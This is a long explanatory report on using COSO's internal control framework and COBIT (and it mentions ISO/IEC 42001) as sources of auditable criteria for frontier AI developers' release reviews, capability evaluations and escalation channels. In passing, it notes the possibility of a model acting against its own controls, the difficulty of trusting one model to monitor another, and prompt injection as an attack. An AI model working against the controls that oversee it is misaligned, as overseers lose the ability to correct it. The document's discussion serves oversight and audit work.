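# COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 as sources of control objectives for AI safety

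## What is a control objective, and why would an AI developer need one?

A control objective is a statement of what a control must achieve. A control is a measure that keeps a risk within bounds, such as a required sign-off or a limit on who can open a file. Both terms come from auditing, where accountants have long judged whether a company's own checks would catch an error or a theft, and are now also used in information technology and artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish policies on how they will prevent severe harm. An auditor needs control objectives to test whether the processes behind those policies work. Three established catalogues (published sets of control objectives, principles or controls) offer some: COSO's internal control framework, ISACA's COBIT, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, an international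 standard on managing AI.

### Paying only for what arrived

A company that buys office chairs faces the risk of paying for chairs it never received. The control objective is that the company pays only for goods that it ordered and received. The control is that a clerk checks the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice against each other before the company pays. If the company ordered 100 chairs at $80 each but the delivery note shows 90, the clerk holds an invoice for $8,000 until someone explains the $800 difference.

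A control objective can stay the same when the control changes. In the mid-1990s the administrative office of the US House of Representatives wanted to stop using invoices, and it asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, for its view. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) accepted the idea in principle. Payment without an invoice could be just as safe if staff still matched what arrived against what the office had ordered, if something prevented a second payment for the same goods, and if payments were made on their due dates. One proposed safeguard against double payment was to cancel each receiving report after use. An auditor who treated checking the invoice as the objective would have failed a system with these safeguards, even though it was sound.

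GAO reviewed only the written proposal and did not test the system. In auditors' terms, it considered design effectiveness, which is whether a control would meet its objective if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether people actually carried it out as designed over a period. The distinction is central to *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that US auditors follow when they examine a listed company's controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB oversees those auditors, and its standard defines a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls".

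At the chair company, letting the clerk who approves payments also record deliveries would be a design failure. A dishonest clerk could then enter chairs that never came, and every document would match. The New York State Comptroller therefore tells state agencies to record the receipt of goods outside the payment process. If the company separates the two jobs, but the clerk approves 200 invoices in the last week of the quarter without opening a single delivery note, the control is well designed but has failed in operation. Under the PCAOB standard, operation also fails when the person doing the check lacks the competence or authority to do it properly, for instance if the purchasing director can overrule the clerk.

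Failures of design and failures of operation call for different evidence. Reading the procedure and walking one purchase through it will usually expose a bad design. To check whether a control operated, an auditor can ask staff, watch them work, inspect the records or redo the check. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and an auditor may not conclude that a control works from asking alone. A control can fail occasionally and still count as effective, because the aim is reasonable assurance rather than certainty. That tolerance suits a company with thousands of invoices better than one with a handful of major model releases a year, where a single skipped check might let a serious problem through.

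The rule for judging the severity of a weakness transfers to AI more easily. Severity depends on whether the controls could plausibly miss a loss and how large that loss might be, not on whether one has already happened. If a developer releases a model without the required tests, a control has failed even if the model harms nobody.

### Who uses control objectives, and what criteria do

Managers use control objectives first, because they have to decide what their controls are for. Internal auditors, who work for the company but answer to its board, then check whether the controls meet those objectives. Outside auditors do the same for shareholders, regulators and customers, who cannot check for themselves. Few outside auditors work on AI developers so far, though an Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,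 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for many more such audits. It says that much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential, so publication alone cannot settle whether a company is safe, and that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

All of these people need criteria, which are the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge what they find. Control objectives are one kind of criteria, as are laws, contracts and internal policies. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual state of the activity, so an auditor without criteria cannot make a finding. The auditor can still say that the company seems careful or careless, but that is a personal opinion, and a colleague with a different temperament might hold the opposite one.

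ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses customer satisfaction as an example of something evaluators can measure in different ways. One evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are defensible, but evaluators using them can reach different conclusions about the same company. Criteria therefore have to be relevant to the people who will rely on the result, complete enough to omit nothing important, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent conclusions with them. Vague descriptions of expectations do not meet these requirements.

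"A named officer approved this version of the model, in writing, before release" is a reasonable starting criterion because two auditors with the same records should agree on whether it happened. They might not agree on whether "the developer takes biological risks seriously", so that statement is unsuitable as a criterion.

### Three processes at a frontier developer

Pre-deployment safety review is how a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Teams assemble test results and evidence that safeguards work, and someone with authority, usually a named officer or committee, approves the release, asks for stronger safeguards or holds the model back. The review fails most obviously when the company launches the model before the review is finished. It can also fail with every signature in place, if the reviewers read results for a version from March but the company ships one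 it retrained in April, or if the people who sign have no power to refuse. Internal use needs review too, because developers often use a model inside the company before releasing it and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists internal deployment as a separate stage with its own testing and monitoring.

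The review depends heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards or a halt. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Governance of these evaluations covers which tests to run and how often, who interprets the results, and how hard testers must try to bring out the model's full capabilities (elicitation).

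A half-hearted test tends to make a model look safer than it is. The model scores below the threshold that would trigger safeguards, so it doesn't get the ones it needs. In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its first year of evaluations and found some lapses of this general kind. One round finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. By February 2026, it also acknowledged that ruling out one threshold, for models that can automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Good governance of evaluations can settle who makes that judgement and on what evidence, although it will not remove the need for judgement.

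Escalation means passing a safety concern, a test result or an incident to someone with authority to act, inside or outside the company. For example, an engineer might notice that a monitoring system has been off for a week and tell her manager, who has a launch on Friday and takes it no further. The board then hears about it from a journalist. Several developers have set up channels to prevent this. Anthropic widened its own in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible breaches of its safety policy. An auditor will find escalation hard to test, because a channel may have no reports either because the company has no problems or because staff are afraid to use it or have never heard of it.

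### Why a safety framework is not enough

Frontier developers already have something like a set of criteria in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It states which dangers the developer will look for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. An auditor should use them, because a company can hardly dispute a finding that it broke its own published rule.

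But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in under three years. The three-day delay shows why this matters to an auditor. The policy at the time required evaluations every three months. After missing that deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testing produces poor elicitation. The reason may well be sound, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. Still, an auditor with only the new policy can confirm that the company keeps to six months but can't judge whether that is often enough. OpenAI also said in August 2026, two weeks before the Astra announcement, that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging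 Face* (2026).

There are respectable arguments for all this revision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It would also be odd to freeze frameworks while the technology changes this fast. But these arguments address whether the new policy is wiser than the old one, not who besides the developer gets to say what counts as adequate. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' procedure, internal auditors assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. If so, the auditors use them, and if not, they work out better ones in discussion with the board and senior management. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors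 to go further and be able to define criteria themselves.

The other difficulty is wording, because many commitments in these documents state an intention but no test of whether it has been met. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, the higher threshold, safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a blog about AI companies' safety practices, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document is not much of a commitment. ICAEW's check for vague regulations is useful here too. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as compliant, the text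 is too vague for an auditor to use as criteria. OpenAI's wording has this problem, because two very different sets of safeguards could both count as sufficient.

Anthropic's three-month deadline, by contrast, was precise enough to determine that the company missed it by three days. A developer has some reason to prefer the vaguer "sufficiently", because no one could identify such a small miss against it.

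*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five AI developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks often leave implicit what the developer means by risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Newer documents written for regulators don't necessarily provide an independent standard either. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published to show how the company's practices align with emerging law, is based on its Preparedness Framework.

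A control objective would fill part of the gap. For OpenAI's commitment, it could be that no model at the High threshold reaches users until a reviewer outside the product team has confirmed that, in tests on that version of the model, the safeguards blocked an agreed share of misuse attempts. People can disagree about the share and the tests, but an auditor could assess the review's design by asking whether it would catch weak safeguards, and its operation by examining the records for each release.

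### The three catalogues

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five US accounting and finance associations, issued *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework is meant to help organisations design and assess controls over their operations, reporting and compliance with the law.

ISACA, an international association for professionals in IT audit and governance, first issued COBIT in 1996 as a set of control objectives for information technology. The current edition, COBIT 2019, has the wider aim of helping an organisation govern and manage all its information and technology.

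The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation directs its development or use of AI. Annex A lists control objectives and controls for such a system.

Financial auditors already use COSO, the oldest of the three, as criteria, and the PCAOB's model audit report gives it as its example. ICAEW warns, however, that neither COSO nor ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is suitable for assurance on its own, and that auditors should first see ISO/IEC 27001 converted into control objectives specific to the organisation. COSO works in a financial audit because accounting supplies the specifics. Each control objective generally relates to a claim in the accounts, for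 instance that the stock on the balance sheet exists, and the failure to guard against is understood to be a material misstatement. AI safety has no agreed list of such claims, so anyone applying COSO, COBIT or Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 to a frontier developer first has to specify which release decision, test result or report the control is supposed to get right.

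## What does COSO's internal control framework ask for?

COSO dates from 1985. Its sponsors are the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, managers and staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that it will achieve its objectives. The definition is deliberately broad and does not limit those objectives to financial ones.

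The framework has three categories of objective. Operations objectives concern how well the organisation does its work, including how well it protects its assets. Reporting objectives concern the reliability and timeliness of internal and external reports, both financial and non-financial. Compliance objectives concern following laws and regulations.

COSO counts following an internal policy as an operations objective rather than a compliance one, so an AI developer that keeps to its own safety framework is pursuing an operations objective, at least until a law obliges it to do so. This matters because management has the most freedom over operations objectives. COSO classes a safety report that no outside rule or standard calls for as external communication, so it doesn't fall under reporting objectives.

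### How COSO became the usual yardstick

COSO owes much of its influence to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate accounting. Section 404 of the Act, and rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003, require managers of listed companies to use a suitable framework to judge every year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. According to FindLaw, a legal information website, the SEC requires at least that the framework be free of bias, allow consistent measurement, include every relevant factor and be relevant to financial reporting.

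The SEC never made COSO compulsory. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) explains that the 2003 rules named COSO's 1992 framework as an example, and that the SEC also cited a Canadian and a British framework. Management chooses the framework, and the PCAOB tells auditors to use the same one. Companies still converged on COSO. Audit Analytics' *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework* found that 99% of audited reports on these controls used the 2013 edition in 2016, up from 82% a year earlier. Audit Analytics found slower adoption where managers reported without an auditor's opinion, with only 70% using the 2013 edition in 2017. GAO (2013) also proposed adapting COSO's principles for federal agencies.

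COSO's wide use is good evidence that auditors can apply it to financial reporting, but much weaker evidence that they could use it to judge whether a model is safe to release.

### Five components and 17 principles

The framework divides internal control into five components, and the 2013 edition attached principles to each. In shortened form, they are:

| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Commitment to integrity and ethical values<br>2. A board that is independent of management and oversees internal control<br>3. Clear structures, reporting lines and authority<br>4. Competent people<br>5. Individual accountability for control duties |
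| Risk assessment | 6. Clear objectives<br>7. Identification and analysis of risks<br>8. Attention to possible fraud<br>9. Identification and assessment of significant changes |
| Control activities | 10. Controls that help bring risks down to acceptable levels<br>11. General controls over technology<br>12. Policies, and procedures that put them into action |
| Information and communication | 13. Relevant, good-quality information<br>14. Internal communication<br>15. Communication with outsiders |
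| Monitoring activities | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations of the controls<br>17. Timely reporting of deficiencies to people who can correct them |

Each principle has several points of focus, which are typical features of an organisation that applies the principle well. One point of focus under principle 2, for example, is that the board has enough independent members. Management may decide that some points don't suit the organisation and substitute others. COSO removed a presumption that every point of focus must be in place, and it does not require a separate assessment of each.

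An internal control system is effective only if each component and relevant principle is "present" and "functioning", terms that roughly match design and operating effectiveness. If a developer has an escalation policy but its staff have stopped using it, the policy is present but not functioning. The components must also work together. A risk team might spot a new danger and a safeguards team might build excellent filters, but the system still fails if the risk team's findings never reach the safeguards team.

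Under COSO, an organisation cannot call its internal control system effective if it has a major deficiency, meaning one that severely reduces the chance of achieving an objective. Strength elsewhere does not make up for the deficiency, so if a developer's board cannot restrain its managers, excellent capability evaluations do not compensate. IAS Plus' *Heads Up — COSO enhances its Internal Control — Integrated Framework* adds that the framework presumes all 17 principles are relevant to every organisation, and that management may set one aside only in rare circumstances.

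The rule leaves room for discretion, because management judges how severe a deficiency is. Management may weigh a control's cost against its benefit, and a principle can be present and functioning even if the organisation does not apply it to the highest standard. Controls that belong to one principle can also count as evidence for another. The SEC noted of the 1992 edition that deciding whether a system is effective is a "subjective judgment".

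### Management supplies the objectives

Under principle 6, an organisation must state its objectives clearly enough to identify the risks to them. Management, not COSO, sets the objectives, with board oversight, and must do so before internal control can begin. COSO says the objectives should be specific, measurable or observable, attainable, relevant and time-bound, and expects management to consider how much variation it will tolerate.

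"We deploy AI responsibly" would fail this principle because nobody could tell from it what might go wrong. "Every new model completes the full set of biological tests before anyone outside the research team uses it" would meet the principle much better, though managers would still have to say whether a test may ever run late, and by how much.

In financial reporting, accounting standards lead to objectives such as recording every sale on time, at the correct amount and in the right account. For operations, COSO accepts that informed and competent people may choose different objectives. A developer could therefore satisfy principle 6 with a very weak safety objective that it states precisely and always meets. Management can also change the objective later. COSO acknowledges part of this problem by listing the suitability of objectives among the limitations of internal control. The developer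 must include any legal minimum in its compliance objectives, but COSO adds no minimum of its own.

### The board and the limits of authority

The board is the nearest thing to an outside check on those objectives. Under principle 2, COSO expects the board to have enough directors who are independent of management, and enough expertise to ask probing questions. Directors should understand what customers, employees, investors and the general public expect, and those expectations help shape the objectives. The board also oversees how management assesses the risk of override, where managers bypass a control.

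At a frontier developer, the directors would need to see the results of capability evaluations, and at least some of them would need to understand those results. They would also need the power to stop a release that the chief executive wants. COSO's list of useful board expertise includes finance, law, pay, technology, and social and environmental matters. It does not include biological weapons or AI model testing, so a developer would have to add these.

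COSO's newer advice to boards is looser still. According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026), COSO turned a planned formal governance framework into a set of guiding principles that boards can tailor. Protiviti approves because directors like some "running room". Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, lists AI among the emerging issues to which boards can adapt the principles. The flexibility may well produce better conversations between directors and managers, but it gives an auditor less to test.

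Principle 3 covers reporting lines and the limits of each person's authority. COSO gives the example of a waste management company whose managers can each approve spending up to a set amount. Larger amounts need approval from someone more senior, and in some cases from the board. A developer could set similar limits based on danger instead of money. The head of a product team might approve a minor update, while a model that reaches a capability threshold would need approval from a senior officer or the board. COSO also wants internal auditors to have direct access to the board or its audit committee, so they don't have to go through the managers whose work they examine.

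### Controls that keep up with the model

COSO includes principle 9 because controls that work under one set of conditions may fail under another. The principle asks for a process to identify significant changes, with early warning systems to anticipate them where practicable. Its examples include new technology, rapid growth and a new chief executive whose focus on revenue suggests to staff that control matters less.

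All of these could happen at a frontier developer, but the product also changes. Monitoring that was adequate for a model that answered questions may be inadequate for a successor that works unsupervised for hours, so the developer should reassess its controls before employees start using the new model, not only before customers do. A quick test during training might provide an early warning by showing that a model is approaching a capability threshold before the full evaluation is due.

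Principle 10 concerns the controls themselves, which COSO divides into preventive controls, which stop a problem from occurring, and detective controls, which find it after it occurs but before the process is finished. For example, an accountant who finds a mistake in March can correct it before the accounts come out in April. A developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them, so any detective control has to work before publication.

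Controls also need to be precise enough for the risk. In COSO's example, a purchasing manager reviews every purchase over $1 million, but this doesn't catch errors in smaller ones. A safety committee that reviews only major launches has the same weakness if a model can become dangerous through a series of small updates.

COSO's tests for processing information adapt well to AI safety. COSO applies them to candy making as well as to invoices. A candy maker needs all the ingredients (completeness), in the right amounts (accuracy), from approved suppliers (validity). An AI developer's reviewers similarly need all the required test results, correctly scored, from approved tests on the version that the company will release.

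The same principle calls for segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both make an error and hide it. Salespeople should not be able to change the price list, and likewise a team with a launch deadline should not set the pass mark for its own model. COSO also says that an organisation typically needs no control activity for a risk it has chosen to accept. That is reasonable when the company would bear the loss, but much less so when the risk falls on members of the public who had no part in the decision.

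Under principle 11, the organisation needs general controls over its technology, covering who has access and how it tests and approves changes. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is an automated control in COSO's sense. COSO considers automated controls more reliable than manual ones as long as the general controls work. An auditor would therefore check who can alter the filter, who approved the last change and whether the approved version is the one running.

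COSO's examples of access misuse involve hackers, disgruntled former employees and a well-meaning employee who borrows a colleague's account, but not an AI model with its own access. Some commenters on the 2013 edition wanted more technical detail or references to specialised technology frameworks, but COSO kept its discussion of specific technologies short.

### Reporting a deficiency

Principle 17 requires timely reporting of deficiencies in internal control. COSO says that organisations usually report a deficiency to the person responsible for correcting it and to at least one level of management above. Management then tracks the correction, and if it is late, the deficiency is usually reported to the next level up. COSO also calls for alternative channels for sensitive information, such as reports of illegal or improper acts, and notes that some deficiencies may need to be reported outside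 the organisation.

COSO's usual practice would help an engineer whose manager took no action on her report that a monitoring system was off, because the manager's superior would also be told. The company would have to switch the system back on and re-examine the procedure that let it stay off.

However, Principle 17 covers deficiencies in controls, and many safety concerns are not control deficiencies. If a model performs alarmingly well on a biological weapons test, the control has worked, because the test detected the kind of capability it was meant to detect. Principle 14, on internal communication, fits that result better but lacks the rule about telling someone one level up.

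### A precedent in sustainability reporting

COSO has already extended the framework beyond finance. The 2013 edition widened its reporting objectives to include non-financial reports, and COSO later published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Sustainability Reporting*. Its purpose, according to the sustainability consultancy G&A Institute, is to build transparency, accountability and trust in sustainability information that people use to make decisions.

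The precedent shows that COSO's principles can apply beyond accounting, but it mainly concerns the quality of information. A company can have excellent controls over its emissions figures while its emissions rise. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be controls to ensure that published evaluation results match what the testers found. Those controls would be well worth having, but they would not show that the results were good enough to justify a release.

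### The 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO turned to AI models more directly in February 2026. Emett (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, applies the five components and 17 principles to systems that generate text, images or code, including agents that carry out tasks. The guidance sorts their uses into eight "capability types". The phrase has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. It refers to the kind of work that a company gives the system:

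| Capability type | Example |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Taking details from customer support emails |
| Data transformation and integration | Applying the same product categories across several online shops |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Collecting ledger data, running reconciliations and assigning follow-up tasks |
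| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Looking for signs of equipment failure in sensor data |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing new privacy rules for a compliance officer |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code that a programmer then reviews |

Emett bases the advice on five characteristics of generative AI. It is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so staff should treat its outputs as claims to check. Its models, prompts and data change often, so risk assessment should be as close to continuous as possible. It scales easily, so small errors can become widespread. It has a low barrier to entry, so companies need to control who can build and use it. Finally, it can help govern itself, for instance when several independent models check one another's outputs.

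The guidance lists seven groups of risks:

- poor, incomplete or unverifiable data
- unreliable or inconsistent outputs, including invented facts
- reasoning that nobody can explain
- breaches of security and privacy
- bias
- dependence on vendors
- changes that outpace the company's governance

An appendix gives each capability type a profile with risks, controls under all five COSO components, measurements and typical records. The profile for workflow orchestration is the most relevant to AI safety because it covers agents that perform multi-step tasks with little human input. The four main risks it lists are that the agent may route work in a way that breaks segregation of duties, misapply a policy, follow routing settings that someone changed without approval, or set priorities for reasons nobody can see.

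To control these risks, the company appoints a steward for each process and decides which changes need approval. It tests unusual scenarios, simulates changes before they go live and requires more than one person to approve them. It tells the people affected when the routing changes and gives them a way to escalate disputes. Afterwards it audits where the work went and studies how often people overrode the system. The suggested measurements also include the number of segregation-of-duties conflicts.

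The accompanying example is a modest one in which an agent sent an internal audit project to a junior employee because someone had tagged staff expertise incorrectly. The company then added a second check for high-risk work.

Other examples in the guidance are similar. In its three longer cases, one system misses contract clauses in scanned faxes, another fails to record a monthly expense after a supplier switches to quarterly bills, and an assistant puts confidential product plans into draft emails to customers. Emett says the examples come from financial reporting, compliance and operations, although the guidance applies broadly across sectors. The intended readers include financial controllers, compliance teams, boards and auditors. The section on vendors warns that a company may know little about how someone else trained or updated the model it uses. A frontier developer is usually the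 one that trained the model, and the guidance would apply most directly to its finance department.

The seven groups of risks include neither catastrophic misuse, such as a customer using a model to help build a biological weapon, nor a model that acts against its controls. The closest wording appears under individual principles. The guidance on fraud mentions agents with "excessive agency", which broadly means more freedom to act than they should have. The guidance on deficiencies refers to "safety and reliability failures", but its examples are false statements in regulated disclosures, biased outcomes, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted inputs to manipulate the system. These pages describe fraudsters and attackers deliberately working against the company, but not a model doing so.

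The omission doesn't mean that COSO considered these dangers and dismissed them, because Emett presents the risks as illustrations for readers who mostly worry about other things. A developer whose objectives included preventing catastrophic misuse would still have to identify the risks to that objective under principle 7, with little help from the guidance.

A developer could use several of the suggested controls with few changes. Emett recommends reassessing risks before a change to a model or its safety filters affects operations, keeping records of the model version and its outputs, and separating the people who configure a system from those who review its work. Using models to check other models is harder to adapt. Two independent models may well catch each other's mistakes on invoices, but a developer worried that a model might act against its controls first needs a reason to trust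 the model doing the checking.

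## What does COBIT ask for?

COSO covers technology in a single principle, and COBIT supplies much of the detail that COSO leaves out. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* (2018) contains 40 objectives for running an organisation's information and technology, each with its own practices and activities. The objectives apply to all the technology an organisation uses to reach its goals, including technology outside the IT department.

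### From control objectives to business objectives

COBIT used to stand for Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology (TechTarget, *Evaluate the COBIT framework 2019 update*). The name suited the 1996 edition, which ISACA (2018) describes as a set of controls for IT. COBIT 4.0 still had high-level control objectives and, according to Microsoft's *Old news COBIT 4.0 released*, added a maturity model for them, a scale of how well developed an organisation's practices are.

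TechTarget's news report *ISACA* noted that COBIT 5, in 2012, put more focus on business objectives rather than control objectives. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 and COBIT 5 Comparison* counts 37 processes in COBIT 5 and 40 in COBIT 2019. The additions include one for data and one for projects. ISACA also changed "manage" to "managed" in the process titles. "Managed IT Changes" describes a result rather than a task, so it looks more like a control objective, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's changes are "managed".

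ISACA still publishes control objectives in the older sense for one purpose, to help companies that have to assess their controls over financial reporting. Its list of publications includes *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley*, now in its fourth edition, but no counterpart for AI safety.

ISACA released COBIT 7 in November 2026, replacing COBIT 2019 as the latest edition. *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new edition expands the activities under the objectives, presents organisational structures by role rather than by task, and adds a module for assessing performance. An auditor used to COBIT 2019 should therefore check an activity's new wording before using the activity as a criterion.

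### Forty objectives in five domains

ISACA separates governance from management. Governance means weighing what stakeholders need, setting a direction and checking that the organisation follows it, which is usually the board's job. Management means planning, building, running and monitoring the work, usually under the chief executive. One of COBIT 2019's five domains covers governance and the other four cover management:

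| Domain | Objectives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, Direct and Monitor (EDM) | 5 | The board's choice of strategy, its instructions to senior managers and its checks on the results |
| Align, Plan and Organize (APO) | 14 | Overall organisation and strategy, with supporting work on matters such as risk, budgets, staff and vendors |
| Build, Acquire and Implement (BAI) | 11 | Defining, buying or building technology and fitting it into the business |
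| Deliver, Service and Support (DSS) | 6 | Day-to-day operation and support, including security |
| Monitor, Evaluate and Assess (MEA) | 4 | Checks against internal targets, internal control objectives and outside requirements |

COBIT identifies which decisions an organisation needs to take, how they should be taken and who should take them. ISACA says that it "does not make or prescribe any IT-related decisions" itself. A frontier developer could use COBIT to work out who should approve a release, but would have to decide for itself how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

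### What an objective contains

Each objective opens with a description and a statement of purpose. The purpose of BAI06, Managed IT Changes, is to deliver changes quickly and reliably while limiting the risk that they disrupt the systems they affect. ISACA then describes seven components that help an organisation achieve the objective.

The process component gives an auditor the most to test. BAI06 has four practices: authorising changes, handling emergency changes, tracking changes and documenting them. Each practice has a list of activities, and ISACA assigns every activity a capability level on a scale of how well an organisation performs the process. One activity under the first practice requires business and technical managers to formally approve each change, although a company may approve frequent, low-risk changes in advance. Each practice also has example metrics, such as the number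 of emergency changes that nobody authorised afterwards, which an auditor could count from the records.

The component on organisational structures shows who is responsible for doing the work and who is accountable for the result. ISACA's principle is that people cannot share accountability. The chief information officer is accountable for BAI06. ISACA's list of 33 roles and bodies includes a chief risk officer and a privacy officer but no head of safety, though companies may adapt the list.

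Information flows list what each practice receives and produces. For example, the first practice in BAI06 produces an approved request for change, which goes to the first practice in BAI07. Auditors can use these lists to see which documents should exist and where each one should have gone. If a system went live but nobody can find the approved request, the auditor reports a finding.

The other four components, which cover skills, policies, culture, and services and tools, are much less detailed. For example, the entry on tools for BAI06 lists only configuration management tools and IT change management tools.

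### BAI07, from plan to review

BAI07, Managed IT Change Acceptance and Transitioning, has eight practices for accepting a change and moving it into use. Suppose a hospital is replacing its appointment system.

The hospital first writes an implementation plan (BAI07.01). The plan sets out the order of the steps, the resources they need, the criteria managers will use to accept the system, and how to undo the change if the new system fails. Technical and business managers approve the plan, and internal audit reviews it where appropriate.

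The hospital also plans how to convert existing appointments to the new system (BAI07.02). Staff rehearse the conversion, back up everything just before the live run, and then compare the converted records with the originals. They keep an audit trail so that someone can retrace the conversion later.

A separate plan covers the acceptance tests (BAI07.03). The hospital bases it on a risk assessment and includes security, privacy and stress tests as well as checks that each function works. Every phase of testing needs clear success criteria. The plan should also establish what happens if the system fails them, such as whether to move to the next phase, stop testing or postpone the launch. Managers will find it harder to explain away a bad result just before launch if they have agreed to this in advance.

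Staff then build a test environment (BAI07.04) that resembles the hospital's real one in workload, data and security controls but cannot interact with live systems. They remove sensitive details from its data as needed and keep the test results for others to review.

A group independent of the development team designs and runs the acceptance tests (BAI07.05). It logs errors and classifies them by seriousness. Before launch, someone verifies that the developers have fixed each error or the hospital has formally accepted it. The managers who own the appointment process, the technical managers and, where appropriate, third parties then sign off on the system.

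To release the system (BAI07.06), the hospital might begin with a pilot in one clinic, or run the old and new systems side by side and compare the results. If significant problems appear, the hospital goes back to the old system. Staff archive the version they are replacing, update the documentation and keep the new version under configuration control, so there is a record of what is running.

After the launch, the hospital provides extra support until the system is stable (BAI07.07). It then reviews whether the system met its requirements, whether it had unexpected effects, and whether the hospital reduced the main risks (BAI07.08). If the review finds problems, the hospital agrees on a plan to deal with them.

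Several of these activities would work as audit criteria with little rewriting. Two auditors should agree on whether the testers belonged to the development team, or whether the sign-off came before the launch. Other activities are looser because staff only have to "consider" something or involve people "as appropriate".

The option of formally accepting an error is more troubling, because BAI07.05 sets no limit on how serious an accepted error can be. The hospital could knowingly launch a system that occasionally deletes appointments and still comply with that activity, provided the right people accepted the fault. BAI07's purpose includes implementing systems safely and in line with "agreed expectations and outcomes", but the organisation and its stakeholders decide what to expect.

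### The objectives around a change

Two objectives deal directly with risk. Under EDM03, Ensured Risk Optimization, the board states how much technology risk the organisation will accept and checks that managers stay within that limit. Under APO12, Managed Risk, managers identify and assess specific risks and bring them within the limit.

Other objectives cover what happens before and after a change. DSS02 covers user requests and incidents, such as a system failure that stops people working. An approved request under DSS02 can start a change under BAI06. BAI10, Managed Configuration, covers keeping a record of the organisation's technology components and how they fit together. It receives the release plan from BAI07 and change status reports from BAI06. The hospital's support plan for its new system would go to the staff who handle incidents under DSS02.

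MEA02 and MEA04 concern checks on all this work. Under MEA02, Managed System of Internal Control, managers monitor the organisation's controls, review self-assessments and report deficiencies. MEA04, Managed Assurance, covers planning and carrying out reviews such as audits, and following up on the findings. The results of control monitoring and the plans for assurance reviews feed into the board's oversight under EDM01, the objective on the governance framework. So if change approvals at the hospital kept going missing, COBIT gives the board a way to find out.

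### How a company chooses its objectives

ISACA does not expect every organisation to give all 40 objectives equal weight. One way to set priorities is the goals cascade, which starts from what the business wants. It has 13 enterprise goals, including competitive products, managed business risk and compliance with the law. Each links to some of 13 alignment goals, which describe what technology should contribute, and those link to the 40 objectives. COBIT 5 had 17 goals in each list, according to ISACA's *Transitioning an Enterprise From COBIT 5 to COBIT 2019*.

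The cascade shows that COBIT starts from value to the enterprise. BAI06 and BAI07 share one primary alignment goal, "Agility to turn business requirements into operational solutions", which supports the enterprise goal of competitive products and services. ISACA's example metrics for these goals include revenue, market share, customer satisfaction and time to market. BAI07's own metrics include the share of releases that cause downtime. None of these metrics measures harm to people outside the company who never chose to use its products.

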